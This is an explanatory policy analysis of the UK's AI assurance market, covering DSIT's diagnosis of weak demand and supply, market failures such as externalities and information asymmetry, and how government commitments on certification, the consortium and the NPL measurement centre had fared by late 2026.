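DSIT says demand is weak because companies poorly understand AI risks and assurance, and supply is weak because standards are missing and outsiders lack access to AI models. In 2024 it responded mostly with information and voluntary tools. By late 2026 the government had helped set up a professional consortium and was paying for a measurement centre, but it had abandoned its self-assessment tool. None of the government's measures gives companies a strong new reason to buy assurance.

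### Four market failures

A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers each act sensibly but the result is worse for society than it could be. Frontier Economics lists four barriers to AI assurance: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. All four could affect a bank considering hiring a firm to test its lending model.

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows more than the other. Suppose one firm offers to test the bank's model for £100,000 and another offers to do it for £20,000. If the bank can't tell whether the more expensive test is better, it will tend to choose the cheaper one, and careful testers will lose business to less careful competitors.

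A positive externality is a benefit to someone who doesn't pay for it. Suppose an audit costs a bank £100,000, saves it £60,000 in complaints and fines, and saves loan applicants £80,000 by preventing wrongful refusals. The audit is worth doing because its benefits total £140,000, but the bank would lose £40,000 by paying for it.

Uncertainty about the AI market discourages investment. While the testing firm spends a year building software to check one type of model, banks might switch to another type or Parliament might require a different check, so the firm may reasonably decide to wait.

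Coordination failure means buyers and sellers each wait for the other to act first. Banks may put off buying audits until there is a certificate they recognise, while testing firms may put off seeking certification until they have enough customers to cover the cost. Both might gain if they acted at the same time.

Frontier's summary doesn't estimate how much business each barrier prevents, but the barriers need different remedies. A trustworthy certificate would help the bank tell good testers from bad ones. Explaining assurance to the bank would do nothing about the externality, unless the bank had underestimated its own £60,000 benefit. To change the bank's decision, the government would have to require the audit, pay part of the cost, or make the bank liable for more of the harm.

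### Do companies understand what they could buy?

DSIT's best-known evidence about demand is that only 44% of survey respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with UK regulations. Houghton and King put this question only to business leaders already using AI. Some of the other 56% may have been neutral or unsure rather than uncomfortable.

The reasons respondents gave for their discomfort only partly support DSIT's explanation. Limited understanding of assurance techniques (50%) and of assurance in general (48%) were common reasons, but slightly more respondents (52%) cited the UK's regulatory approach. Guidance can explain what a bias audit is, but it can't explain rules the government hasn't yet decided on, and DSIT described the regulatory approach as "still developing".

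Respondents knew some techniques much better than others. Almost all (98%) knew of risk assessment, and 62% knew of bias audits. Only 37% knew of model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it works badly, and 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Houghton and King attribute these percentages to the business leaders surveyed, without limiting them to AI users, so the figures presumably include people whose companies use no AI.

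The 98% is weak evidence that companies assess the risks of AI. A factory manager may know risk assessment well from fire safety but never have tried it on an AI system. The low figure for model cards is more informative because the term has little meaning outside AI. Some companies may still keep similar records under another name.

The survey also asked all 1,347 respondents which term they preferred for the processes that ensure AI works as intended. 30% chose "AI governance", 20% chose "AI quality assurance" and 10% chose "AI assurance", so the two terms containing "assurance" were together as popular as "AI governance".

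DSIT treats inconsistent terminology as a separate barrier because it could make British services harder to sell abroad. There is little evidence that it loses firms much business. One banker found the term "AI assurance" "too woolly", but a bank can buy a bias audit without using that term.

DSIT's economic analysis suggests a different problem, that most companies that buy assurance do so to protect their reputations. These companies will tend to pay for checks on the dangers that the public notices. Thinks Insight & Strategy found that focus group participants worried about physical and psychological harm and about job losses, but most struggled to see how technology could treat job applicants unfairly. If few applicants would suspect bias, a recruitment company that cares only about its reputation has little reason to buy a bias audit, and giving the company more information wouldn't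 change that.

### Why independent assurance is hard to supply

In 2024, AI assurance had very few of the signs of quality that buyers can look for in most professional services. In the UK, the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses the organisations that issue certificates, so customers can find out whether a certificate is credible. By September 2025 some certifications existed, but the UK government found their quality hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

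UKAS was then piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. This accreditation is useful, but the standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work, so a bank with excellent procedures could still receive a poor audit of its lending model.

As evidence that poor quality is a danger, DSIT cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed "mention, recommend, or incorporate" metrics that could lead to harm. The Forum reviewed tools published by governments and international organisations, including guidance and self-assessment frameworks, rather than a sample of products on sale in the UK. By DSIT's wording, a tool could count towards the 38% merely by mentioning a problematic metric.

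In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government stretched the finding further by citing it as evidence that some assurance tools "on the market" do not work. The 38% figure is a warning about official guidance, the kind of help DSIT was planning to offer. Some commercial tools are probably poor too, but the Forum's figure doesn't show how many.

Outside testers also need access to the systems they test, and how much depends on the type of audit. A governance audit can rely on the bank's paperwork, but empirical and technical audits need data or the lending model itself. Companies often hesitate to share these for fear of losing trade secrets, and some don't keep the information in a usable form.

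Developers already have this access, which DSIT thinks may partly explain why they are the largest group of suppliers. One technical way to narrow the gap is to use secure enclaves, protected computing environments where an outsider can run tests without either side exposing confidential material. The government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such enclaves.

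Participants in the focus groups thought that assurance from a profit-motivated developer alone would not be trustworthy, and they wanted an independent, expert body to provide it. DSIT adds that a developer may accept more risk than the people who use its product would.

Most participants said that knowing a product was certified would be enough for them to trust it, without further details. But people who rely on a certificate this way won't notice if the checks behind it are poor, so certification without good standards could lead them to trust products they shouldn't.

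### Guidance or requirements?

DSIT's plans in 2024 depended on persuading companies to buy assurance voluntarily. There is a reasonable case for this, since standards are still in development and requiring audits by law before experts agree on what makes a good one could lock companies into bad methods. Compulsory checks also burden small firms more. The UK government gives the example of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost has put many firms off.

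Making audits compulsory could also worsen the information asymmetry. A bank that must have an audit but can't judge its quality may look for the cheapest firm that will let it pass.

The case for requirements rests mainly on the externality, which better information does not remove. Some of DSIT's evidence also supports the case. DSIT reports that British buyers of assurance increasingly look to foreign laws, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, when deciding what they need. It also found that financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals were key customers for specialised firms. These industries are heavily regulated, but they also have more to lose from mistakes, so regulation may not fully explain their demand. Assurance providers told the DRCF that regulators could help drive demand, though the providers would benefit from that demand.

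In their Social Market Foundation briefing, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways recommended that the government draw up a three-year roadmap to mandatory assurance standards, in coordination with the EU and the US. Three years would leave some time to improve the standards before anyone had to meet them. They also proposed £50 million for prizes and other payments for achieving specific technical goals. The payments would encourage new technology, and mandatory standards would create customers for it.

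The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, takes a middle position. It thinks market forces can help but will need support from policymakers and regulators, such as subsidies for certification, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. A subsidy deals with the externality directly. In the earlier example, £40,000 towards the audit would let the bank break even.

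The institute has also polled the public, and 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. This makes it unlikely that public opinion is the main obstacle to firmer rules, although people can support a regulator without wanting compulsory audits.

Defence shows how the government could create demand without a new law. In the January 2026 study from the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, Karner and colleagues found that the sources of demand for assurance in defence and security included policy requirements, the danger of serious errors, and the need to check what AI suppliers claim. The government is the main customer in this sector, so it can make assurance a condition of buying. It has less influence over a private lender or retailer. The study also found that information asymmetries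 limit supply in defence, so requirements would not solve every problem there.

Private customers may be creating some demand of their own. In June 2026, techUK wrote that investors were requiring evidence of assurance and that insurers were taking it into account. This conflicts with Tim Gordon's remark in 2025 that companies could get insurance without assurance. Practice may have changed since, but techUK gives no figures.

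Voluntary measures are probably adequate where a company's AI failures mostly hurt the company itself, because it has good reason to pay for checks once it understands them. They look much weaker for lending and recruitment, where a biased system mostly harms people who don't decide whether to test it.

### What became of the promises?

DSIT made several commitments in November 2024, with mixed results:

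| Promise | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Assurance Platform | Unclear; absent from the 2025 roadmap |
| AI Management Essentials | DSIT consulted on a draft, then decided not to publish the tool |
| Terminology tool | Unclear; absent from the 2025 roadmap |
| Work with the AI Safety Institute | The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is involved in work on measurement |
| Roadmap to third-party assurance by the end of 2024 | Published on 3 September 2025, eight months late |

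The loss of AI Management Essentials matters more than its modest content suggests, because DSIT had hoped to build the questionnaire into government procurement, which would have given suppliers a commercial reason to complete it. The government could still ask suppliers to meet an existing standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, but that would probably cost small firms more than completing a free questionnaire.

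techUK's *One year on* (2026), a summary of progress since the roadmap, mentions neither the platform nor the terminology tool. DSIT may have shelved both or merged them into other work.

The roadmap deals with a narrower problem than the 2024 report. DSIT had started with customers' lack of demand, but the roadmap's four barriers (quality, skills, access to information and innovation) all concern supply. The roadmap also contains no incentives for companies to take up assurance, which Frontier had suggested.

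To improve quality, the government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the professionals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. This is sensible while methods are changing quickly, since a well-trained auditor can adopt a better method sooner than a certification scheme can. But building a profession will take years, and even the planned code of ethics is voluntary.

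The consortium responsible for this work started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it with DSIT's support. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) describes it as a partnership between the government and BCS. techUK leads its Industry Advisory Group, which is meant to represent companies that build, buy and use AI. In its first year, the consortium has to write the code of ethics, set out the skills assurance workers need, and map the information they need from clients.

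By September 2026 all three tasks were under way and none was finished, which is unsurprising after three months. techUK still listed the lack of an agreed skills framework and of a professional body among the sector's problems. The organisations doing the work also have a stake in the outcome. BCS had already called for assurance professionals to be registered and could end up registering them itself, while techUK's members include sellers of assurance and companies that would have to open their systems to auditors. These organisations are hard to leave out because they have the expertise, but their involvement makes strict rules on auditors' access less likely.

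The roadmap's main spending commitment was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of assuring highly capable AI, with applications due to open in spring 2026. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls it a "central pillar" of the fund. According to Find a Tender (2026), the government's register of larger contracts, NPL received £10.5 million before VAT by direct award, for work from April 2026 to March 2030.

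If that money came out of the £11 million, only £500,000 would remain for other applicants. With VAT, the contract comes to £12.6 million, more than the whole fund, so at least some of the money may have come from elsewhere. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry updated in July, still describes the fund as an £11 million initiative. In September, techUK planned to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests the spring opening was delayed.

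Customers can't compare two firms' results if the firms measure bias differently. The Centre could still help here, because common methods of measurement would make it easier to see which firm did the better job. NPL also wants to help researchers develop and pilot assurance tools, which should bring some benefit outside the laboratory. It is too early to judge the results. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gives 10 November as the date of the opening event, seven months after the contract was due to begin.

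The government has put far more money into the AI Security Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October, partly to develop technical standards, which may eventually be useful to commercial assurers. But the institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, so a bank that wants an ordinary lending model checked will still have to find a private firm and judge the firm's quality itself.
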